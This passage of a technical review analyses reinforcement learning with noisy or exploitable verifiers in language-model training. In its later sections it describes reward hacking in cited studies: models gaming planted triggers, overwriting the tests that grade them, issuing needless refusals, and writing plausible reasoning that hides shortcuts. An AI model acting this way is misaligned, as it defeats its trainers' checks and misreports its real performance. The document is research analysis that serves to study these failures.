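The narrowing depends on how training changes the probabilities. Rad and colleagues note that it would not occur under natural-gradient updates, which compensate for a rare approach getting fewer updates. The two correct approaches would then stay at 60% and 40%, apart from sampling noise. A real language model also shares its parameters across approaches and prompts, so the effect could be weaker or stronger than in the simplified model. Rad and colleagues' experiments measured only first-attempt accuracy,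 so they do not show whether one approach took over.

Gao and colleagues' runs with a small bonus offer some direct evidence that training can narrow the range of answers without making them compete, though these runs used a continuous quality score instead of pass/fail grading. With λ at 0.25 in groups of two, mean-centred training reduced the number of distinct answers from 4.33 to 3.10. Team-GRPO, which does not set answers against each other, reduced it to 3.18, so rewarding quality was enough to cause most of the loss.

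Another measure of variety is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Rad and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that training with verifiable rewards mainly improves the first attempt, while success over many attempts can fall. Rad and colleagues' own model doesn't explain such a fall, because in it a verifier that is better than chance raises the total probability of a correct answer on every prompt the language model can sometimes solve, so pass@k rises too, even if only one correct approach survives.

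Small groups and shared parameters could explain why training makes a model less likely to solve a hard problem in many attempts, even if answers don't compete. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time, so it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. About 92% of the time, a group of eight answers will contain no correct one and so give no signal about that problem. If training on other problems meanwhile lowers the success rate to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls to 23%.

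### Variety is not the same as risk

The risk prediction concerns how much scores vary, so fewer distinct answers do not show that a policy has become more cautious. The number of distinct answers and the variation in scores can still rise or fall together. In the four-option task, Team-GRPO's predicted policy has an average quality of 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.34, while mean-centred training in groups of two has an average quality of 1 and no spread. But each option in that task had a fixed quality, so no option was a gamble, and the spread came entirely from choosing options of different quality.

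The ranking experiments do not test the risk prediction either, because none varied the number of winning answers while keeping everything else the same. ArenaRL spaces its prizes evenly, which in theory does little to encourage risk-taking. ArenaFlow is closer to a top-heavy contest, because it can double the advantage of decisive steps in above-average attempts and adds no matching penalty for below-average ones. That should favour more variable attempts, but ArenaFlow's advice library and step credit would make any change in the spread of attempts hard to interpret.

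ArenaRL's setup would allow a cleaner test. With the same judge and group size, one model could train with a prize for first place only and another with equal prizes for every place but last. Tournament theory predicts that the first model's plans will vary more in quality, even if their average quality is lower. Scoring each plan many times with a separate judge would show whether the plans varied more or the judge was inconsistent.

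## Training experiments with verifiers that err at random

When a verifier errs at random, its rewards separate right answers from wrong ones less reliably, but the policy can't learn to exploit the errors. Tournament theory predicts that such errors slow learning and that a wider prize spread makes up for them. Experimenters can test this by taking problems with a reliable answer key or test suite and randomly flipping some of the verdicts during training.

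### How random errors shrink the advantage gap

Rad and colleagues summarize a verifier's errors in one number, which statisticians call Youden's index:

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate).

J equals the average reward of a right answer minus that of a wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong answers more often. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so in large groups the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is J/σ.

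Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so J is 0.7. The table shows the advantage gap under GRPO. The figures for groups of eight are exact, and those for large groups use J/σ.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Large groups, no errors | Large groups, with errors | Groups of eight, no errors | Groups of eight, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
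| 95% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 2.47 | 1.57 |

In the second row, 5 of every 100 answers are right. On average, the verifier accepts 4 of these and 9.5 of the 95 wrong ones, so about 70% of the accepted answers are wrong. Training still favours right answers because each one passes 80% of the time, while each wrong answer passes only 10% of the time.

In mean-centred training, the same errors shrink the gap by 30% at every difficulty. GRPO loses more on the hard prompt because false positives also raise σ there, from 0.22 to 0.34. Rad and colleagues suggest that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed, but for GRPO that holds only for prompts where about half the answers are right.

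If p is the share of wrong answers and η the step size, their simplest model has p change at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)².

Wrong answers disappear if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, their share changes only through random sampling. As long as J stays positive, noise in this model changes how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up.

The expression J/σ resembles the Lazear–Rosen condition, where the incentive to work is the prize spread times g(0), and g(0) halves when the standard deviation of luck doubles. But σ in GRPO measures more than luck. Even with a perfect verifier, whose verdicts involve no luck, σ reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the answers to a prompt are correct. Workers in a noisier contest settle at a lower level of effort, while a policy with a positive J keeps improving. Luck can weaken a worker's incentive but can't reverse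 it, because g(0) is never negative, whereas a negative J does reverse the policy's incentive.

### Code training with different error rates

To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems, groups of eight and no penalty for drifting from the reference model. Unit tests gave each program's true result, which they then flipped independently at the chosen rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps and measured first-attempt accuracy on 594 other problems. Before this training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of them.

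| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the sign of J, and the gains shrink as J falls. The size of the collapse in the last row doesn't fit as well. That run's advantage gap was only −0.20 at the start of training, compared with +0.68 for the run with a false-positive rate of 0.70, yet the model lost almost everything it could do. Rad and colleagues suggest that overlong answers, which the training library cuts off and scores as zero, may explain part of the collapse.

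The runs ended after two passes through the data, so the experiment does not show that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training. Rad and colleagues take no position on what would happen later.

In the two runs with a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their result on the last stage of training, but that result implies the opposite. According to it, the remaining errors shrink in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the verifier never rejects a right answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. On that basis, the run with only false positives should have finished better.

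The formula J/σ gives a simpler explanation. About 87% of the model's first answers were wrong, so false positives affected many answers and raised σ to 0.44, while false negatives affected few and left σ at 0.19. In large groups, the gap would be 0.68 with false positives and 1.56 with false negatives. In the experiment's groups of eight, the figures are 0.60 and 0.75. If 87% of the answers were right instead, the effects of the two kinds of error would be reversed. False positives should therefore do more harm on hard problems, and false negatives more on easy ones.

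### Errors that a whole group shares

In Rad and colleagues' experiments, each answer had its own chance of a wrong verdict. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also applied errors to whole groups. They trained models with GRPO on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, using 16 answers per group and rewarding each answer by the share of tests it passed.

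A group-level flip turns every pass in the group into a fail and every fail into a pass. If four answers would have earned 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, they earn 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 after the flip. The best answer becomes the worst, and every advantage changes sign. A shared shock in the tournament sense would leave the order and advantages unchanged, so these flips don't test the shared-shock prediction even though they affect the whole group.

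Training can still work with many such flips because most groups still move the policy in the right direction. If the experimenter flips a share p of groups, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the original. Each batch in these runs had 48 prompts, so at a flip rate of 20%, about 38 groups moved the policy in the right direction and about 10 moved it in the wrong direction.

The table gives Qwen3-8B's average scores on 90 other problems late in training, taken over two checkpoints and three to six runs. The untrained model scored 0.487.

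| Groups flipped | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

At 20%, the difference from clean training has a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. These late scores are weak evidence of training speed, because a slower run can still reach the same level by the end. The runs with rewards flipped in half the groups varied widely, and their best checkpoints averaged 0.599, above the untrained model. This is probably because the experimenters never flipped the penalty for answers without a code block, so the policy could still learn to produce one.

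Plesner and colleagues then compared four kinds of noise, each at a rate of 10%. The table gives the best validation reward. Most settings had only one or two runs.

| What each flip affects | GLM4-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| Every test, whole group | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| One test, whole group | 0.891 | 0.893 |
| Every test, one answer | 0.866 | 0.864 |
| One test, one answer | 0.875 | 0.854 |

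Flips that affect single answers lower performance by 3 to 5 points, while flips that affect the whole group lower it by at most about 1.5. All four kinds of flips have the same effect on an answer's expected reward, so the difference must come from how the errors are distributed within a group.

Groups in which every answer is right probably explain much of it, since they become more common as the model improves. A group-level flip leaves 16 right answers tied, so it changes nothing. If each verdict instead has a 10% chance of being flipped, at least one of the 16 answers is marked wrong 81% of the time. If only one is marked wrong, it gets an advantage of −3.87, though it is as good as the others. These errors cancel on average, but they add a lot of noise.

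Another experiment comes closer to a shared shock. For each group, the program randomly decided whether to fail every passing test, with a probability of 50%, and separately whether to pass every failing test, with a probability of 5%. If only one of these happened, all the answers tied at 0 or at 1, and if both happened, the rewards were reversed. About half the groups therefore lost their signal, and only 2.5% were reversed. The best reward in a single run was 0.896, almost the same as in clean training. The extremely harsh verifier removed information without misleading the policy, which is roughly what the shared-shock prediction implies.

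The prediction that a uniformly harsher verifier has no effect strictly applies only to continuous scores, where the verifier can subtract half a point from every answer. When grading is pass/fail, a slightly harsher verifier raises the pass mark, so some answers that would have passed now fail.

Real verifiers' errors also cluster within groups. Gupta and Joshi cite a second audit by Xin, which found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of this. If a checker rejects every right answer to a problem because of its notation, the whole group ties.

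### Corrections and the prize spread

An experimenter who knows a verifier's error rates can try to undo their effect. The standard method replaces each reward r with

(r − false-positive rate) / J.

With the rates of 10% and 20% from the earlier example, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. Right answers then earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0, as they would from a perfect verifier.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) applied this correction to Dr. GRPO in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. Subtracting the group mean cancels the shift in the formula and leaves only the division by J, which here multiplies every advantage by 1.43. The correction therefore only widens the prize spread, and the experiments test the second half of the noise prediction.

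They flipped verdicts on single answers and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, or on MATH.

| Model and test | False-positive and false-negative rates | Spread multiplied by | No errors | Errors, uncorrected | Errors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 1.43 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.4, 0.5 | 10 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
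| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 1.43 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 3.33 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.1, 0.2 | 1.43 | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 3.33 | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

The wider spread improved accuracy in all 16 settings tested with artificial errors, but in most of them it recovered only part of the lost accuracy. In the Lazear–Rosen model, a wider spread would restore effort completely, but in training it also amplifies the noise.

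Llama-3.2-1B did better when trained with verifier errors and the correction than with no errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization. But their training objective also penalizes drift from the reference model, and the correction scales up the advantages, which makes this penalty relatively weaker. That might have helped even with perfect verdicts. A run with clean rewards and the same scaling would test this.

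The correction has no effect under ordinary GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation removes both the shift and the multiplier. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the error-free standard deviation. This restores some weight to prompts with mostly right or mostly wrong answers, which lose the most from noise. With a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, the method raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.7% to 77.9%, close to the 78.4% reached with clean rewards.

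They also used real reward models and estimated their error rates from a sample of known answers. The gains ranged from 2.3 to 6.7 points in mathematics and from 0.1 to 1.5 points in code. With GRPO, they also tried the reward correction without the new divisor, which by their algebra gives the same advantages as no correction. The scores still differed from the uncorrected ones by −3.7 points with one reward model and +0.8 with the other. Equivalent runs can thus differ by as much as many of the reported gains, which suggests caution about the smaller ones.

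*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests two corrections. The backward correction uses the formula above. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. If that rate is 20%, each accepted answer gets a weight of 0.2 and each rejected answer a weight of −0.8. Right answers then have an average weight of zero, and wrong ones average −0.7 if the false-positive rate is 10%. Both corrections replace the group-relative advantage, because normalizing afterwards would cancel them.

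The forward weight is the reward minus 0.8, so the forward correction is REINFORCE with a fixed baseline. By the classical baseline argument, its expected update for each prompt has the same direction as in uncorrected mean-centred training. Any benefit must therefore come from how much each prompt counts or how noisy the updates are. Changing the false-negative rate only moves the baseline, which fits Cai and colleagues' finding that the correction worked about equally well when they gave it the wrong rate.

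Correcting for verifier errors nevertheless helped substantially in one test by Cai and colleagues. Their verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the answer's format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 20.3% before training and 17.6% after uncorrected GRPO, but 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. J was positive for both formats, so the analysis by Rad and colleagues doesn't explain why uncorrected training made the model worse. A run with mean-centred advantages would show whether the improvement depended on using the error rates.

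With a real rule-based checker, the gains were smaller. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge rechecked some of the rejected answers to estimate the false-negative rate, and the forward correction then raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points on four models. Accepting the answers the judge approved instead did worse than using the original checker on three of the four models.

### How much random noise training tolerates

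Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about noisy verifiers. Lv and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, flipped the rewards of 40% of questions and still raised Qwen2.5-7B from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of up to 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi attribute most such conflicts to differences in the errors and the training setup.

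| Study | What shares an error | Training setup | Errors | Score without → with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | All answers to a question | PPO | 40% flips | 75.9% → 72.0% |
| Plesner and colleagues | All answers in a group | GRPO with clipping, no drift penalty | 20% flips | 0.890 → 0.884 |
| Rad and colleagues | Nothing | GRPO with clipping, no drift penalty | J = 0.7 | 20.8% → 18.6% |
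| El Mansouri and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Nothing | Dr. GRPO with a drift penalty, no clipping | J = 0.7 | 52.2% → 39.5% |

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that under GRPO with a drift penalty, the policy settles at a lower accuracy when rewards are noisy, however long training lasts. The effect is easiest to calculate for mean-centred training, where a penalty of strength β lets the odds of a right answer grow by a factor of at most e^(J/β). If β is 0.04 and the model starts by solving a problem 10% of the time, its accuracy on that problem can rise above 99.99% when J is 0.7, but only to about 58% when J is 0.1.

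At that strength, the penalty matters only when the verifier is close to useless, so it can't explain the 13 points that Qwen3-4B lost at a J of 0.7. The fixed training budget and the missing clipping are more likely causes. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points. El Mansouri and colleagues found that their correction still helped with clipping in place.

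Persistent errors do more harm than errors redrawn each time a prompt comes up. Plesner and colleagues redrew theirs, so a group that pushed the policy the wrong way on one pass would probably push it the right way on the next. Zhu and Kang, whose results Gupta and Joshi cite, replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. For such a problem, the verifier always rejects the right answer and accepts a common mistake, so J is negative on that problem even if it is positive across the whole dataset. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

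The choice of model also matters. In the experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. The model's general instability may have contributed, since in Plesner and colleagues' runs it peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505 even with clean rewards.

The result hardest to reconcile with the J analysis comes from training on random rewards, which carry no information. As Gupta and Joshi recount, *Spurious Rewards* (2026) found that such rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. J is zero for random rewards, so the average advantage of every answer is zero too. Researchers disagree about the cause of the gains. Clipping may amplify habits the model already has, or the model may have seen the test problems before. Given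 the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition, and Llama models improved little or got worse.

These doubts also apply to other noise experiments with Qwen models on the same benchmark, since some of the improvement might not depend on the rewards. They apply less to the result from Lv and colleagues, because their Qwen model learned nothing once half the questions had flipped rewards.

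## Training experiments with verifiers that can be gamed

A verifier with exploitable errors can pass an answer that doesn't do the intended task, which researchers call a hack. Tournament theory predicts that the policy will learn to hack, that it will learn faster when the prize spread is wider, and that a hack will gain less as more answers in the group use it. But any training that rewards passing should encourage hacks, even if answers aren't compared within a group, so the experiments have to show what the comparison adds.

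### A rare hack on a prompt the model cannot solve

If a model can't solve a prompt but hacks the verifier in 1% of its answers, about 15% of groups of 16 answers will contain a hack. A lone hack has an advantage of √15, or 3.87, under GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, and 0.94 under mean-centred training, which doesn't. Some groups contain more than one hack, which lowers the average advantage of a hack slightly, to 3.70 and 0.93. Since 1% of answers are hacks, the average push towards hacking per sampled answer is 0.037 under GRPO and 0.009 under mean-centred training.

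| Group size | Lone hack, GRPO | Average push, GRPO | Average push, mean-centred | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 2.65 | 0.026 | 0.009 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 3.87 | 0.037 | 0.009 | 4.0 |
| 64 | 7.94 | 0.067 | 0.010 | 6.8 |

The division does not favour hacks over correct answers, although these figures make it look dangerous. Both pass, so both get the same advantage in any given group. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) confirm the earlier result that, with pass/fail rewards, the division changes only how much each prompt counts. If the model solved the prompt correctly 1% of the time instead of hacking it, the correct answer would get the same push of 0.037.

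The division can still help hacks indirectly, because it gives extra weight to prompts with very low or very high pass rates. If hacks occur mainly on prompts that the model can't solve, and correct answers mainly on prompts that it solves half the time, the weighting strengthens hacks more than correct answers.

Part of the fourfold difference comes from a larger step overall, because in groups of 16 the division also roughly doubles the push on an evenly split prompt. If a developer halved the learning rate to compensate, the rare hack would still get about twice its mean-centred push.

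### Planted triggers

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted exploitable errors in otherwise perfect verifiers to see what a policy does with them. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using four answers per prompt and DAPO, which divides by the standard deviation. Each flawed verifier had its own rule for accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones. The table gives first-attempt accuracy on 500 new sums, as judged by a perfect verifier.

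| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts results within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

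The exploitable false negatives did little damage because the models learned to avoid the rejected format. The exploitable false positives did much more damage, though the amount depended on the trigger. Rewarding "Certainly" did less damage than rewarding "python", because a model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly. When "python" was rewarded, the models stopped doing the arithmetic and instead wrote something that looked like code and made up its output.

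With the tolerant verifier, nearly every wrong answer was passing by about step 50. In most groups, all the answers then received the same reward and gave no training signal, so accuracy stopped improving. This fits the prediction that a trick brings less advantage as more answers use it, but that also happens without a tournament.

The verifier's error rate at the start of training poorly predicted how much it would harm training. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the correct result, it made fewer errors at first, but the final training results were worse, especially for OLMo.

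They then trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word triggers, one per run. For each trigger they measured how often it appeared before training and its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers containing it. A positive value means that answers with the phrase are correct more often than usual. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

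| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases associated with correct answers stalled training at a middling level. Phrases associated with wrong answers caused collapse if they were common at the start and faded if they were rare. Gupta and Joshi summarize the result by saying that damage follows the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. Both factors matter, but their product doesn't correctly rank these four runs by damage. It is slightly negative for "let me verify", which did almost no harm, and positive for the two phrases that did moderate harm.

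A trigger must also earn a false pass often enough to be exploited. When "python" earned one only 80% of the time, neither model fully collapsed, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit it. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that is too low, but that quantity is computed from the true rewards, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger earns a false pass. A simpler explanation is that proper arithmetic eventually passes far more than half the time and so earns more reward than the trigger. Training should then favour arithmetic if each answer is credited for its own average reward.

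Verifier errors that developers did not plant can have similar effects. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94% of outputs became a stock opening phrase that the judge model tended to accept. In another experiment, five of ten repeated runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers, so chance can decide whether a policy finds an exploit.

Natural errors can also be nearly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines false positives from a test suite already in use. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaks raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20 points.

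### When hacks displace correct answers

A verifier that accepts both hacks and correct answers doesn't determine which of them will spread. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out the condition for plain gradient ascent on the pass rate, with no groups and no division. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Write v_H, v_G and v_N for the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise the log-probability of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers fastest. The hacked share grows exactly when

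(v_H − v_G) · (v_G − v_N) + q · |v_H − v_G|² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive when an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones. The second term, hack bias, is never negative and, for given directions, grows with the share of hacks.

The simplest case has one hack, one correct answer and one rejected answer, each with its own parameter. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if hacks already make up more than half of accepted answers. The more common type of accepted answer comes to dominate. Rad and colleagues find the same pattern in their analysis of several correct approaches.

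A language model's answers share parameters, so the threshold can be higher or lower. This may explain Egashira and colleagues' rare triggers. If a phrase appears mostly in wrong answers, learning to answer correctly makes it less common, and the hack bias is too small to offset that decline while the phrase is rare.

Moya and colleagues tested the theory on small simulated policies. When hacks made up 10% of accepted answers, correctness rose along with the pass rate. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

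They also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a string of digits according to a rule given in the prompt. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint was a hack. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with groups of eight. The table gives averages over five runs on new prompts.

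| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacks among accepted answers | 56.2% | 97.8% |

The model started with a hacked share above one half, the threshold in the simplest case. A second starting mixture, with a hacked share of 61.2%, gave a similar result. In both cases, fine-tuning had taught the model to hack before GRPO began, so the experiment shows how hacking spreads, not how a model discovers it. The GRPO runs divided by the standard deviation, and no matching run omitted this step. But the theory predicts this growth even without the division or a group.

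Another set of runs kept the group comparison but changed the information about correctness. Moya and colleagues checked some or all of the accepted answers against the true result and used these audits to add a correction to each GRPO update that made hacks less likely. Accuracy rose to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Comparing answers within a group therefore doesn't lead to hacking if something else in the update separates hacks from correct answers. The verifier's own record can't separate them, because, as they prove, it would look the same if every accepted answer were correct.

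### Hacking that fails, retreats and returns

A policy may attempt a hack before it can carry it out. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. The models could overwrite the code that tested their solutions, although the prompt never suggested it. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled, plus another 3 for passing every test.

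Hacking went through three phases in all five repeats with each model:

1. For about ten steps, many answers replaced the tests, but with new tests that the model's own code failed, so they earned little.
2. For the next 15 steps or so, the models mostly tried to solve the problems and seldom succeeded.
3. From about step 25, they went back to replacing the tests, now with ones that anything would pass, and this soon dominated training.

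By the end, according to Gupta and Joshi, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of problems in one attempt.

Wu and Tang argue that hacking returned because honest reward was scarce. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer, did return to hacking. They also limited how many correct answers could count towards each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 brought hacking back sooner in both models.

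A hack gains less when more of its group passes honestly. In the earlier example with groups of 16, the average push towards a 1% hack falls from 0.037 to about 0.009 if the model also solves the prompt half the time. This resembles a contest in which honest answers hold hacks back, but the push also falls under mean-centred training, from 0.009 to 0.005, and plain REINFORCE would have the same expected direction as mean-centred training.

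The limit on correct answers doesn't isolate the effect of comparing answers within a group either, because it removes part of the training signal for solving problems and also changes the baseline that hacks are scored against. A cleaner test would let every correct answer count in the update and change only the baseline. So far, the results show that the policy moves towards whichever behaviour earns more reward, which it would also do without a group comparison.

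### Three algorithms and one exploitable reward

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO, RLOO and DAPO on the same exploitable reward. Versions of Qwen3-VL answered questions about images and were supposed to refuse only the risky ones. Whatever the question, the reward was +5 for one exact refusal sentence, +1 for a near match and −1 for anything else, with a deduction for long answers. A larger model then judged which answers were hacks, such as needless refusals. Proper refusals of risky requests did not count as hacks.

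| Algorithm | Hacking rate, 2 to 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2 billion, 48.5% at 4 billion, 45.5% at 8 billion |

Yao and colleagues conclude that GRPO is the safest choice when the reward is unreliable. They suggest that its normalization dilutes extreme rewards, while RLOO passes them on in full.

The arithmetic partly supports this. If one answer in a group of eight uses the exact sentence and the other seven earn −1, its advantage is 2.65 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO. The gap between its advantage and the others' is 3.02 under GRPO and 6.86 under RLOO. If half the group uses the sentence, the gap is 2 under GRPO and still 6.86 under RLOO. The prize spread was therefore 2.3 to 3.4 times as wide under RLOO at the same learning rate, and the policy learned the hack faster, as the gaming prediction implies.

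RLOO's wider spread, however, comes only from the size of the rewards, which Yao and colleagues set 6 points apart. With rewards of 1 and 0, the gap between advantages under RLOO would be 1.14, and GRPO would have the wider spread. Even with the rewards they chose, GRPO has the wider spread at the start of training, before the model has produced the exact sentence. One near match alongside seven failures gets an advantage of 2.65 under GRPO and 2 under RLOO.

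An optimizer such as Adam largely offsets the larger advantages, but it doesn't offset the change in balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting from the reference model. GRPO divides the rewards but not this penalty, so the penalty becomes two to three times as strong relative to the reward once the exact sentence appears.

The dilution account has more trouble explaining DAPO, which also divides by the standard deviation but hacked as much as RLOO at 2 billion parameters. DAPO's improvement with size must have another cause, and Yao and colleagues point to its clipping rule. At 2 billion parameters, RLOO reached a high training reward first, then DAPO, then GRPO, so GRPO may have hacked less partly because it had made less progress when training ended.

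Dividing every RLOO reward by 6 would test the step-size explanation. If the explanation is right, reward hacking should then develop more slowly under RLOO than under GRPO. Comparing the algorithms at equal training reward would also help test the explanation.

Changing the reward criteria had at least as large an effect as changing the algorithm. In a separate set of GRPO runs, the first reward depended only on whether the model refused, and favoured refusal in doubtful cases. Adding credit for matching a reference answer and reducing the incentive to refuse cut the hacking rate from 42.6% to 25.5% in the smallest model and from 18.3% to 11.9% in a 32-billion-parameter model.

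### The same hacks with and without the division

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the division directly by removing only that step and keeping the reward the same. They trained Qwen models on mathematics and programming using the sum of two rewards, one for correctness and one for something easier. In mathematics, the easier reward was for a negative final answer or a short response. In programming, it was for a program that ran quickly or one that stopped almost at once. The table shows the share of new problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

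| Easier reward | 1.7B, correctness only | 1.7B, GRPO | 1.7B, Dr. GRPO | 4B, correctness only | 4B, GRPO | 4B, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative answer | 48.1% | 2.6% | 3.6% | 63.4% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Short response | 48.1% | 13.8% | 17.4% | 63.4% | 22.0% | 21.2% |
| Fast program | 32.5% | 9.6% | 13.2% | 59.3% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| Program that stops at once | 32.5% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 59.3% | 10.8% | 7.5% |

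Removing the division helped slightly in five of the eight comparisons and hurt slightly in the other three. Every model did far worse than with correctness alone. In the negative-answer runs with either formula, almost every final answer was negative, though only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer.

Egashira and colleagues also repeated their main runs with Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, and got the same plateaus and collapses. The one notable difference was that accuracy with Dr. GRPO began to fall after about 200 steps with the tolerant verifier. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained models with RLOO, which also omits that division, and the models learned to exploit loopholes planted in mathematics and code tasks. Some of these models wrote plausible reasoning that hid the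 shortcut.

The division may still change how quickly the hack takes over. Li and colleagues simulated a policy that starts with 42% hacks and 28% correct answers, where both always earn the same reward. In groups of eight, the hack took over in all 300 runs of each method. It typically reached 90% of answers after 2,433 steps under GRPO and 7,258 under Dr. GRPO. This threefold difference is close to the ratio between the two methods' multipliers when nearly every answer passes, so a larger step size for Dr. GRPO would remove most of it.

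The reward for passing the verifier therefore explains the hacking in these experiments better than competition within the group does. Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, when the two rewards have equal weight, training ends up favoring the easier one from any starting point. The proof covers GRPO, Dr. GRPO and the exact policy gradient, which uses no group. Tournament theory correctly predicts that the policy learns to game the verifier, but a policy trained on one answer at a time would learn to do so too.

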